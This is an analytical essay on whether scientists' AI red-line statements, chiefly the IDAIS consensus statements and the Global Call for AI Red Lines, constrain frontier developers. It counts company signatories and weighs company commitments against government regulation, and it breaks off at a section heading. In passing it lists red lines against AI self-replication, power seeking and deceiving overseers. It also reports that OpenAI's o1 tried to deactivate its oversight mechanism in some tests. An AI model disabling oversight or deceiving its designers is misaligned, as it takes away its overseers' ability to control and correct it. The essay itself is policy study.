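# Whether scientists' AI red-line statements bind the companies building frontier models

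## What the red-line statements say and what it would mean to bind a company

An AI red line is a limit on what an AI system may be able to do, or on what people may use it for, that holds whatever the benefit of crossing it. Since October 2023, groups of Chinese and Western scientists have signed a series of statements proposing such limits. The best known come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that four computer scientists started: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Each meeting ends with a consensus statement, which the participants sign but which has no legal force of its own.

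The systems that worry these scientists come from a small number of frontier developers, companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and Zhipu AI in China. Few people from such companies have signed the statements. Whether the statements can still limit the companies depends partly on whom the signatories asked to act and partly on what "bind" means for a text that is neither a law nor a contract.

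### The five dialogues

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The participants asked governments to register powerful models, require independent audits of their developers, and define red lines that, if crossed, would mean immediately shutting down the system and all its copies. Their text appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research group at Berkeley. In Beijing in March 2024, they named five red lines and sketched a plan to enforce them. In Venice that September, they asked states to treat AI safety as a global public good, with emergency agreements between governments, proof of safety from developers, and independent research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, according to the organisers' overview, *International Dialogues on AI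 Safety*, they asked for mandatory safety assurance from developers, verifiable global red lines backed by an international body, and research into systems that are safe by design. In London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), they asked states to recognise the spread of AI-enabled cyberattack and biological misuse as a common threat and to commit to preventing it.

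The demands on companies became more specific over these two and a half years. At Oxford the scientists set shutdown as the penalty for crossing a red line, but didn't say what the lines were. The Beijing statement named specific lines but left out the shutdown. The Venice text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), would require developers to demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross lines such as the Beijing ones. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. A model below them would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further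 training or deployment.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) judged that much of the Shanghai statement repeated earlier ones. Concordia AI is a Beijing safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement. But the scientists now wrote that some existing systems already undermine their creators' efforts to control them, whereas earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future.

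The London statement differs most from the others, and its full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), does not contain the words "red line". The signatories instead described capability thresholds in cyber operations that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They also gave developers a longer list of tasks than before, including identity checks on users of the most dangerous models, early access for defenders, and filtering hazardous biological data from the training material of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose release is irreversible. By 2026 the scientists did not regard company promises as enough, because they wanted governments and developers to have the cyber thresholds "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

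### The Beijing statement and whom it addresses

The Beijing text is the one that supplies the actual list, and it is short enough to go through whole. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) the signatories begin with the danger, which they describe as catastrophic or even existential within our lifetimes. They recall the coordination between governments and scientists that helped to avert nuclear war, and propose red lines as a way to coordinate again. They call the list non-exhaustive and undertake to extend it at later meetings. It has five entries:

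- Autonomous replication or improvement: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
- Power seeking: no AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Assisting weapon development: no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
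- Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross one of the other four lines.

Every entry has an AI system as its grammatical subject. None mentions a company, laboratory or government, so the list by itself gives nobody a duty. The entries also differ in kind. Those on replication, cyberattacks and deception cover what a system can do, so a model that could mount a cyberattack but never had would already be over the line. The power-seeking entry covers what a system does, and the weapons entry mostly covers what it enables other people to do.

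*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that a regulator can have a capability tested before release but can enforce a limit on use only after misuse or harm has occurred. A red line on capability therefore applies while the developer can still choose what to train and release.

It is harder to tell how much any of the lines would demand, because they attach no figures to "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently". The replication entry can also be read strictly or leniently. The strict reading bars a company from building a system that could improve itself without human help, even if staff supervise every run, so it would stop a training run. The lenient reading allows such a system as long as it never improves itself without a person's approval. A company can always assign someone to approve, so this reading might add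 little more than a sign-off to a training run.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers, some of them at frontier companies, who disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous AI research could work. One interviewee at a frontier company expected "a nightmare to get people to verify that they are adhering to these rules". Interviewees also raised the problem of defining self-improvement, since even optimising a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, might count. A former frontier researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That description is fair, because a fixed line makes no allowance for particular cases and so leaves no room to argue for an exception.

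The signatories follow the list with what they call a roadmap to enforcement, which consists of thirteen sentences under the headings of governance, measurement and technical collaboration. The table covers these sentences in order. Where the signatories wrote only "we", the right-hand column gives the party that would have the power to act.

| What the sentence demands | Who would have to act |
|---|---|
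| Governance regimes that keep systems from breaching the lines | Nobody named; governments by implication |
| Immediate domestic registration of models and training runs above thresholds of computing power or capability | "We"; in practice governments |
| Registration that shows governments the most advanced AI within their borders and lets them stop dangerous models | Governments |
| Globally aligned requirements against crossing the lines | Domestic regulators |
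| Access to global markets only where domestic regulations meet the global standards, as an international audit determines | States, with an international auditor |
| Measures against the spread of the most dangerous technologies, with broad access to the benefits of AI | "We"; in practice mostly states |
| Multilateral institutions and agreements on artificial general intelligence, with means of enforcement | "We"; in practice states |
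| Methods that make the lines testable before any real risk of crossing them | "We"; in practice researchers |
| Investment in red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and automated evaluation | "We"; in practice funders, researchers and developers |
| Convincing demonstration that a system will not cross the lines | Developers |
| Joint work on the technical and social challenges of advanced AI | The international scientific community |
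| A stronger global research network, through visiting programmes and conferences | Nobody named; scientists by implication |
| At least one third of AI research and development budgets for safety | Developers and government funders |

Two of the thirteen sentences explicitly mention developers, and one of those makes the same demand of governments. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, also classifies the IDAIS statement as applying primarily to government. A company executive reading the statement in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that most of it was not addressed to companies.

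The market-access sentence would still seriously harm companies if states acted on it. The audit examines a country's regulations rather than a company's model, so a developer in a country with lax rules could lose its foreign customers however careful it was. But no company can breach the scheme until there are global standards, an auditor and governments willing to close their markets.

The sentence about proof could affect what companies build more than any other. Usually a critic has to show that a product is dangerous, but this sentence would make the developer show that it is safe. At Oxford, Bengio had called on developers to demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deployment, and CHAI quoted Russell as saying that if they could not, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The Beijing wording is softer in two respects. First, its examples of acceptable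 proof range from empirical evaluations to mathematical proofs. A test can show that a model did not do something during the test, while a mathematical proof would show that it cannot. Second, the wording does not specify who has to be convinced, whereas the developer had to satisfy regulators at Oxford and domestic authorities at Venice. A company that runs its own tests and finds them convincing has therefore arguably done what the Beijing sentence requires.

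The budget share is different because a company could meet it without waiting for any government. The company could also meet it in full and still release the same models.

The organisers took the red lines directly to some of the companies concerned. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that on the second day in Beijing the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, and to chief executives including Kai-Fu Lee of the model developer 01.AI. After the Shanghai meeting, the participants again met senior executives of Chinese technology companies. Being shown the statements did not commit the executives to anything.

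### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a separate campaign, began in September 2025 during the 80th session of the United Nations General Assembly. It has a much wider range of signatories, including former heads of state, Nobel laureates and writers as well as computer scientists. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. The call urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

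The signatories ask only governments to act. The agreement they want would eventually bind companies, and it should "build upon and enforce" existing frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments so that every provider of advanced AI answers to the same thresholds. A company would have the same duties whether or not it had signed the Call. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* noted at the launch that the signatories demanded no concrete next steps and only suggested pathways towards a treaty.

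The Call also contains no list of red lines. On the campaign's longer page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, the organisers say they endorse no particular red lines and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. They give examples of limits on use (AI control of nuclear launch, mass surveillance) and limits on behaviour, including the Beijing ban on self-replication.

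The organisers' examples differ in whether they would prohibit development, deployment or both. They would prohibit deploying systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction, developing or deploying self-replicating systems, and developing systems that people could not shut down after losing control of them. A limit on deployment alone would leave a company free to train a model and use it only internally. The organisers say enforcement would combine a treaty, national laws with licensing and penalties, and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that checks compliance.

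### Four senses of "bind"

People who disagree over whether red-line statements bind companies often mean different things by "bind." The word can refer to at least four things: a legal duty, a promise, pressure, or a rule that the company adopts for itself.

A legal duty binds a company whether or not the company agreed to it, and a public authority can punish a breach. The European Union's AI Act, for example, prohibits anyone from offering "unacceptable risk" applications in the Union. Scientists cannot create a legal duty by signing a statement. Diplomats cannot create one for companies directly either, because a treaty such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI binds the states that join it and reaches companies through the laws those states pass.

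A promise commits only the companies that make it, and others can hold them to it even if no court will. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, are promises of this kind. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the companies' commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.

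Pressure can work without the company's consent, through staff who may resign or protest, customers who may leave, and the opinion of peers. The organisers of the *Appel mondial* describe a case from early 2026, in which Anthropic refused to remove limits from its $200 million contract with the US Department of War. Those limits barred the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In an open letter, more than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees called on their employers to hold to the same limits. The letter is evidence of pressure on the two firms, but not that either gave way.

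The last relation is a rule that a company adopts for itself, usually in a safety framework, its published rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. For models above a critical level of cyber-offence capability, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's contract restrictions are of the same type. In both cases, the company writes the rule, interprets it and may change it. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) considers the same arrangement in robotics. Red lines that a community sets for itself may give too weak a legal basis for holding violators to account, but unlike a statute, they can apply worldwide.

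A limit can move from one of these forms to another. The Venice signatories wanted their assurance scheme to build on companies' existing frameworks, and the London signatories wanted voluntary thresholds turned into law. The Global Call's organisers write that companies have already begun to put red lines on AI behaviour into practice through their frameworks. The frameworks and the red lines do cover some of the same subjects, but this doesn't show that the statements influenced the companies, because a company worried about cyberattacks might have written the same rule even if no scientist had signed anything.

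### The test of constraint

A statement constrains a company if it changes what the company trains or releases. Cancelling a training run would count, as would withholding a model's weights, removing a dangerous capability before launch, or postponing a release. Postponement counts because the London signatories asked for time to assess risks and repair vulnerabilities, which matters most for open-weight models. Publishing a framework, hiring a safety team, or signing another declaration does not count. Any of these may lead a company to change what it builds, but a company could also do all three and still release the same model on the same day.

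The test is independent of the four senses of "bind". A law that prohibits a product no company wanted to sell imposes a duty but constrains nobody. A promise tied to thresholds the company chooses may never take effect, because the company can set them high. Staff pressure imposes no duty but might still stop a release. Although much money was at stake, Anthropic's refusal to its military customer is evidence about the terms on which people may use a model, not about which model the company trained or released.

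Nobody can observe what a company would otherwise have done, so the evidence has to be indirect. The best evidence is a recorded plan that the company later changed, with a stated reason. A comparison with a rival that had a similar model but no red-line rule is weaker but still useful. The change must also be traced to the scientists' statement, since companies also hold models back because of cost, poor results, lawsuits or accidents. The statement counts as a cause only if it helped bring about the law, promise, pressure or company rule that changed the company's conduct.

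### Personal and company signatures

Signatures matter here mainly as evidence of a promise, and they are easy to misread. A personal signature is by someone who works for a company, but it does not commit the company. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists signatories with their posts. Sam Bowman, who signed in Venice, appears as a member of technical staff at Anthropic and an associate professor at New York University. Those posts identify him but do not bind Anthropic or the university.

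A senior executive's signature does not by itself bind the company. Zhang Peng, who signed in Beijing, is the founder and chief executive of Zhipu AI and presumably has the authority to commit it. But he signed as one of a list of individuals, and the statement included nothing about what Zhipu would do.

A company signature is a commitment made in the company's name by someone entitled to make it. The Seoul commitments have signatures of this kind. The Global Call is a less clear case. Its organisers offer separate forms for individuals and organisations, and the organisations listed on the *Appel mondial* page include Z.ai, the name under which Zhipu AI now trades. This is more than an employee's signature, but the text above the list is an appeal to governments in which no signatory makes any commitment about its own models. Similarly, in robotics, Boston Dynamics, the Chinese manufacturer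 Unitree and several other firms signed an open letter calling for regulation of the weaponisation of general-purpose robots.

A statement is a company's promise only if the company signs it and the text commits the company to do something. The Beijing statement contains little that would commit a frontier developer, even if one had signed it in its own name. Only two of its sentences name developers as the ones to act.

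## Who from American and Chinese AI companies has signed

Five people who worked for frontier developers signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements, four from Chinese companies and one from an American company. The table gives the total for each dialogue and the posts under which the five signed.

| Dialogue | Signatories | Signatories from frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 20 | None listed |
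| Beijing, March 2024 | 25 | Zhang Peng, founder and chief executive, Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research, ByteDance |
| Venice, September 2024 | 33 | Tang Jie, chief scientist, Zhipu AI; Sam Bowman, member of technical staff, Anthropic |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | Zhu Yibo, co-founder, StepFun; Sam Bowman, Anthropic |
| London, April 2026 | Not established | Not established |

The totals for Oxford, Beijing and Venice come from the IDAIS participant directory, which marks the statements each person signed. The Shanghai row is less certain because it comes from a copy of the IDAIS site on another domain. That copy lists 19, 24 and 31 names for the first three dialogues. It omits one organiser at Oxford and Beijing and two professors at Venice, but the company names are the same in both sources. For London, Tsinghua AIR published the full text without the signatories' names and reported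 only that the scientists and governance experts present had drafted and signed it.

Bowman signed twice, so the five people account for six of the 110 signatures on the first four statements. No signatory of these statements listed a current post at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the four founders of the dialogues, is a former president of Baidu, but he signed as a Tsinghua professor.

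Several other signatories had ties to the industry. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the San Francisco non-profit Center for AI Safety, appears on the Shanghai list as an adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and to the data supplier Scale AI. An adviser cannot commit a company and may not know its plans. Tian Tian, chief executive of the Chinese firm RealAI, signed in Beijing and Shanghai, but RealAI sells AI security products and does not train frontier models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are the hardest to classify because they do train large models. Their staff signed at every dialogue from Oxford to Shanghai, including four people in Venice. As publicly backed research institutes, they do not belong in a count of companies, but any tally of Chinese model builders with signatories should include them.

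The count could also be too low, because the organisers list one post for some people and three for others. Bowman and Tang appear with both a company and a university, but a professor who works part-time at a company could appear under the university alone. The Oxford row is therefore marked "none listed" rather than "none".

The participants in a dialogue sign its statement, so a company may be missing from the signatures because its staff did not attend, rather than because they refused to sign.

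### Briefings for Chinese executives

The executives the scientists briefed after the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues are not on record as endorsing either statement. IDAIS attributes the enthusiasm in Beijing only to the officials, and Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI, who attended that meeting, is not one of the 25 signatories.

In Shanghai, the scientists argued that managing deceptive AI systems needs global coordination. The organisers named no executive or company in their account of that meeting and reported no response. An executive who attended either meeting knows what the scientists want, which could matter if a regulator or employee asks why the company ignored it.

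The scientists presented their proposals in person to executives in China, whose companies had already supplied most of the industry signatures. The organisers report no comparable briefing for American companies. In Venice, the second day was for policymakers, including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, who signed the statement. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, so sponsorship does not explain which companies took part.

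### The extinction-risk statement of 2023

Leaders of American AI companies have signed collective statements outside IDAIS, which drew one American company signature in two years, or two counting Bowman's second. In May 2023, five months before the first IDAIS dialogue, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of the three best-known American developers, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who would later sign IDAIS statements, headed the list of signatories.

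The Center for AI Safety's statement is a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center said it kept the statement short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it hoped to make it common knowledge how many experts shared that concern. The statement sets no red line or threshold and doesn't name who should do the mitigating, so a chief executive could sign it without changing any of the company's planned training runs.

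Earlier that spring, Elon Musk had signed an open letter that made a more specific request, a six-month pause in AI development, and he launched xAI the same year. Jackson (2025) recalled the letter in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, a report on the Global Call. A personal signature therefore does not reliably predict what the signatory will do, let alone what a company will.

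### Company staff on the Global Call

The Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025 is the best place to look for ordinary employees, because anyone could sign it through a form, and students, schoolteachers and a parish priest did. The next table counts only the people in its *Individual Signatories* list who gave a current post at one of seven employers.

| Employer | People | Posts they gave |
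|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 17 | Nine research scientists, three research engineers, four software engineers, one product manager |
| Google, outside DeepMind | 12 | Six software engineers, two research scientists, three product or programme managers, one forensics consultant |
| Anthropic | 8 | Seven members of technical staff, one team lead |
| OpenAI | 4 | Three members of technical staff (one leads interpretability research), one research engineer |
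| Microsoft | 2 | One data scientist, one design manager |
| Meta | 1 | One software engineer |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | 1 | Its founder, Tang Jie |

Forty-four people in the table work for American companies and one works for a Chinese company. Some of the 44 are senior specialists. Evan Hubinger leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests the company's alignment methods, and Zachary Kenton leads a Google DeepMind group on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. They probably know more than most signatories about how close current models are to the red lines. None of the 44 listed a job that would let them decide whether to release a model.

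Thirty-eight of the 44 signatories from these companies were among the initial signatories, including all those from Anthropic and OpenAI. The much longer list that follows adds only one person from Google DeepMind, three from elsewhere in Google, and one each from Microsoft and Meta. Few more employees signed after the technology press covered the launch, although signing took only a few minutes. The organisers seem to have found most of the willing staff before they published.

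Two other senior people from American developers signed the Call. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* and Jackson both name Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* adds Anthropic's chief information security officer, who is responsible for protecting the company's systems and model weights. Counting these two, at least five people from OpenAI and nine from Anthropic signed.

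Z.ai is the only Chinese company in the table with both a founder's personal signature and its own name on the Call.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

A month later, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a much stricter demand. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. By superintelligence they meant systems that could outthink people at nearly every cognitive task. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported more than a thousand signatories, again including Hinton and Bengio.

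The Beijing red lines would prohibit particular abilities, and a company could in principle still build very capable systems that lacked them. The superintelligence statement is harder for people at several frontier developers to sign, because it would prohibit the goal those companies have set for themselves.

The Future of Life Institute later checked eight companies for signatures. It found signatures from six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, but none from those companies' leadership. It found none from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, and one from Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng.

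A stricter demand seems to lose some employees' support but not all of it. Google DeepMind had 17 signatories on the Global Call and five on the stricter statement, Anthropic had eight and six, and OpenAI had four on both. The comparison is rough because the two campaigns recruited separately and the institute counted only people who were still employed when it checked. Even so, ten people at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly asked governments to prohibit what their employers are trying to build.

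### Researchers from America, founders from China?

Across these lists, the signatories from Chinese companies seem to be founders and executives, while those from American companies include both researchers and executives. Bowman, a researcher, is the only signatory of the IDAIS statements from an American frontier developer, and the signatories of the superintelligence statement from American AI companies were also researchers. However, three chief executives signed the extinction-risk statement, and an OpenAI co-founder and an Anthropic executive signed the Global Call.

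The more a statement asked for, the less senior its highest-ranking American signatories were. Chief executives signed a sentence about the importance of a risk. A co-founder and a security chief signed the Global Call, which requested red lines but left diplomats to settle their content later. Only staff below the leadership signed the superintelligence statement, which called for a prohibition. Timing could explain part of this, because companies had far more money at stake in 2025 than in early 2023. But it cannot explain the difference between the Global Call and the superintelligence statement, which came out only a month apart. With so few statements, the pattern could also be due to chance or to whom the organisers chose to approach.

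Zhang, Tang, Li and Zhu are the only four signatories from Chinese AI companies. Together they signed six times across the IDAIS statements, the Global Call and the superintelligence statement, and four of those signatures came from Zhipu's two leaders. The other two signatories are ByteDance's head of research, who is neither a founder nor the head of the company, and a co-founder of StepFun, a Shanghai start-up. It would be more accurate to say that Zhipu's leaders sign such statements than that Chinese executives do. Nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba signed, though their models are at least as well known abroad.

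The two countries seem to differ in whether junior staff sign. Dozens of American engineers and researchers signed the Global Call, but no engineer at a Chinese frontier developer did. The Future of Life Institute also found none at the three Chinese companies it checked. Any explanation has to account for both this absence and the few founders who signed.

### Why these people and not others

Academic ties are the explanation with the most evidence. Two of the four founders of IDAIS are at Tsinghua University, where Tang is a professor of computer science. Bowman also has a university post, and Li is a fellow of three learned societies in computing and engineering. Scientists who organise a meeting of scientists tend to invite people they know from research, and in China some of those people also founded or run companies. This would explain why Zhipu took part so early. It explains Zhang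 Peng's later signature less well, because the IDAIS directory lists no university post for him and the superintelligence statement came from an American campaign group outside the Tsinghua network.

The Chinese signatories plausibly had official approval, since a Chinese executive would have reason to avoid signing a public text that the government disliked. Some signatories were also close to the government. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, signed in Shanghai. The officials' enthusiasm in March 2024 is limited evidence of approval, because the organisers date it to the day after the scientists had settled the text.

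The wider political climate has also been favourable. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects official statements going back to 2017 and quotes President Xi Jinping in July 2026 on the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI is an American research group whose chief executive signed the Global Call, and its memo gathers the encouraging statements, so it is not a balanced survey of Chinese policy. Xi spoke after all the signatures counted here, and he asked for laws, monitoring and emergency response, none of which is a prohibition. Zhang had already gone further by signing the superintelligence statement.

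Approval might be necessary for signing, but it can't be enough on its own, or DeepSeek and Alibaba would presumably have signed too. The need for approval might also explain why junior staff haven't signed. A founder with government contacts can find out whether a statement is acceptable, while an engineer has no easy way to ask and little to gain from taking the risk. No Chinese employee has publicly given that reason, though, and a simpler explanation is that the French and American groups behind the two wider campaigns may have reached few people at Chinese companies.

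Company size helps explain the differences among Chinese companies. The founders of Zhipu and StepFun, who are still close to the research, signed. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, employs far more people, and its signatory was a head of research. But size does not explain the pattern in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies still run by their founders. Their chief executives are not on the IDAIS lists and, by the Future of Life Institute's count, did not sign the superintelligence statement. American companies have more staff hired to study AI risk. Several signatories of the Global Call have job titles in safety, alignment or oversight, and such people would be more likely than most colleagues to hear of a red-line campaign and agree with it.

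Legal advice might explain the missing signatures, but the lists contain no evidence for this beyond the absences themselves. A company lawyer might warn that a chief executive's signature could later be used in a lawsuit as proof that the company knew of a danger. The 2023 statement counts against this explanation, because three chief executives signed it even though a sentence about human extinction is about as quotable in court as anything they could sign. Lawyers may have become more cautious since then. A written company policy on open letters, or an employee's account of being told not to sign, would be proper evidence.

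Antitrust law is an even weaker explanation for the missing signatures. Competitors who agree to delay products or limit what they make risk prosecution, so a joint promise by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to hold back certain models might well need legal clearance. The Global Call and the superintelligence statement ask governments to act and involve no such agreement between companies. American courts generally protect joint appeals to government from antitrust claims, even when the signatories are competitors.

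Commercial interest fits the American lists better than either legal explanation. Jackson reported at the launch of the Global Call that AI vendors were reluctant to support binding regulation, which would explain why the signatories became less senior between 2023 and the superintelligence statement. Fear of public opinion is an unlikely alternative. A Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, which SiliconANGLE reported alongside the statement, found that 64% wanted work on superhuman AI banned or suspended until someone proves it safe. The institute has an interest in that result, but even if the figure were much lower, many Americans would still agree with an executive who signed.

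Commercial interest could also explain Zhang's signature, though this is more speculative. A universal prohibition would take away the leading developers' advantage, while a company behind them would lose less and might gain time to catch up. But other companies behind the leaders would have had the same reason to sign, and the Future of Life Institute found no signatories from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Zhang and Tang may have signed simply because they agreed with the content.

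## Three views on whether a company must sign to be constrained

Few people at frontier developers have signed the red-line statements, and whether that matters depends on how a limit affects what a company trains or releases. Supporters of the signature view think a company keeps only to limits it has accepted, so campaigners should concentrate on winning company signatures. Supporters of the government view regard the statements as advice to governments and care little whether companies sign. Supporters of the enforcement view expect competition to lead companies to ignore both the statements and any voluntary signatures, so they trust only enforceable rules with inspectors.

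Most people who argue for these views want binding law eventually. They disagree about what can constrain a company before that law exists and what would make the law work.

### The case for winning company signatures

Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the most detailed case for company commitments in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). He begins with the lack of government action. By January 2025, the American and Chinese governments had agreed on little about frontier AI beyond the principle that a human should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, models were improving quickly and developers' own tests were producing worrying results. OpenAI's o1, for example, tried to deactivate its oversight mechanism in 5% of cases.

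If governments aren't acting, only the companies can. The British and South Korean governments therefore went directly to the developers. At Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes Michelle Donelan, then the UK's digital secretary, describing the companies' task as "establishing thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models".

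Singer argues that as more companies make similar commitments, an informal industry consensus forms and creates "a floor" of measures against the most serious risks. This presumably appeals to developers partly because a company that spends months on safety testing loses less if its rivals do the same.

The floor is of limited use if it covers only one of the two leading countries. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign at Seoul, although the organisers had approached others. Singer therefore attached great importance to the similarly worded domestic commitments that seventeen Chinese companies signed that December. He also pointed to a precedent for pledges becoming law. In 2019 and 2020 a Chinese industry alliance produced recommendations and a self-discipline pledge, which he credits as the basis for later Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

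Singer's claim is weaker than the strict signature view, which holds that a limit constrains a company only if the company accepts it. He calls voluntary commitments "not a replacement for regulation" and describes them as temporary scaffolding that companies could put up until governments build something permanent. The strict view is false in general, since companies regularly lose court cases under laws they opposed. A more defensible version is that, where no law applies, consent is the most direct way for a scientist's limit to become a company's own.

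The main difficulty with relying on consent is that a company will sign only a text it finds acceptable. The American signatures suggest this, because the signatories became less senior as the demands grew. Singer noticed something similar in China. The Seoul commitments centre on red lines and what a company will do when it reaches one, whereas the Chinese commitments put more weight on securing data and infrastructure. He suggests that red lines might have looked too restrictive while the Chinese government wanted to signal that it was embracing AI. The companies did accept thresholds at Seoul, but each company sets its own. A minimum standard that every company must agree to could end up requiring no more than the least willing company was already doing.

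A supporter of company commitments can answer that they only have to improve the least careful companies. If the most careful developers change nothing but a careless one starts testing for biological risks, the commitments have achieved something. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the signature view more modest, because signatures might then have little effect on the companies with the most capable models, which are the most likely to reach a red line first. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, seems to have wanted more. Commenting on the Seoul thresholds, she told Computer Weekly that it was "vital to get international agreement on the 'red lines'", which implies a shared line rather than a separate one chosen by each of the sixteen companies.

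### The case for addressing governments

Bengio and Russell have mostly addressed governments. In a comment for the Global Call, printed on the *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* page, Russell wrote that highly capable AI could be the most significant event in human history and that "world powers" must "act decisively to ensure it is not the last". In his own comment, Bengio blamed "the current race towards ever more capable and autonomous AI systems" and asked for international collaboration.

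Bengio's diagnosis explains why the scientists at Oxford addressed governments, giving them the responsibility to "rein in reckless competition" in the statement that CHAI published. If the danger comes from a race, a company that stops by itself doesn't end it, because its rivals carry on. Only somebody with authority over all the companies can slow the race down.

Russell's "Full stop" was still a severe demand on companies, but under the Oxford text a developer has to satisfy regulators, so its own agreement is unnecessary. Similarly, a drug regulator can refuse a drug whether or not the manufacturer has endorsed a statement by pharmacologists.

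The argument also depends on governments listening. FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), quotes Ya-Qin Zhang's claim that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' results and statements as a reference for policy and regulation. Zhang co-founded the dialogues and named no law or policy, so his claim is weak evidence unless someone can trace specific wording from a statement into a rule.

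Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens the dialogues to Pugwash, the Cold War conference where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice dialogue, so it isn't a neutral judge. No weapons manufacturer had to sign anything at Pugwash, but the governments those scientists advised owned the weapons, so a persuaded government could change its own behaviour. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a persuaded government still has to pass a law and make a company obey it.

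A statement can influence companies through technical standards as well as through law. Few of the signatories hold company posts, but some are well placed to shape standards. Sebastian Hallensleben, who signed in Venice, chaired the European standards bodies' joint committee on AI. An assistant chief executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed the same statement. On the government view, such people may be more useful signatories than a chief executive, because they help write requirements that companies must later meet.

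Employees can also push their employer to observe a limit it never accepted. The organisers' page for the Global Call lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, among its prominent signatories. Pachocki is well placed to raise a red line inside OpenAI, though his signature doesn't show that he has done so.

At Oxford, however, the scientists had already asked leading developers for the one-third safety budget, as "a minimum spending commitment". That request for a company commitment fits poorly with the idea that company agreement is unnecessary.

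### What independence requires

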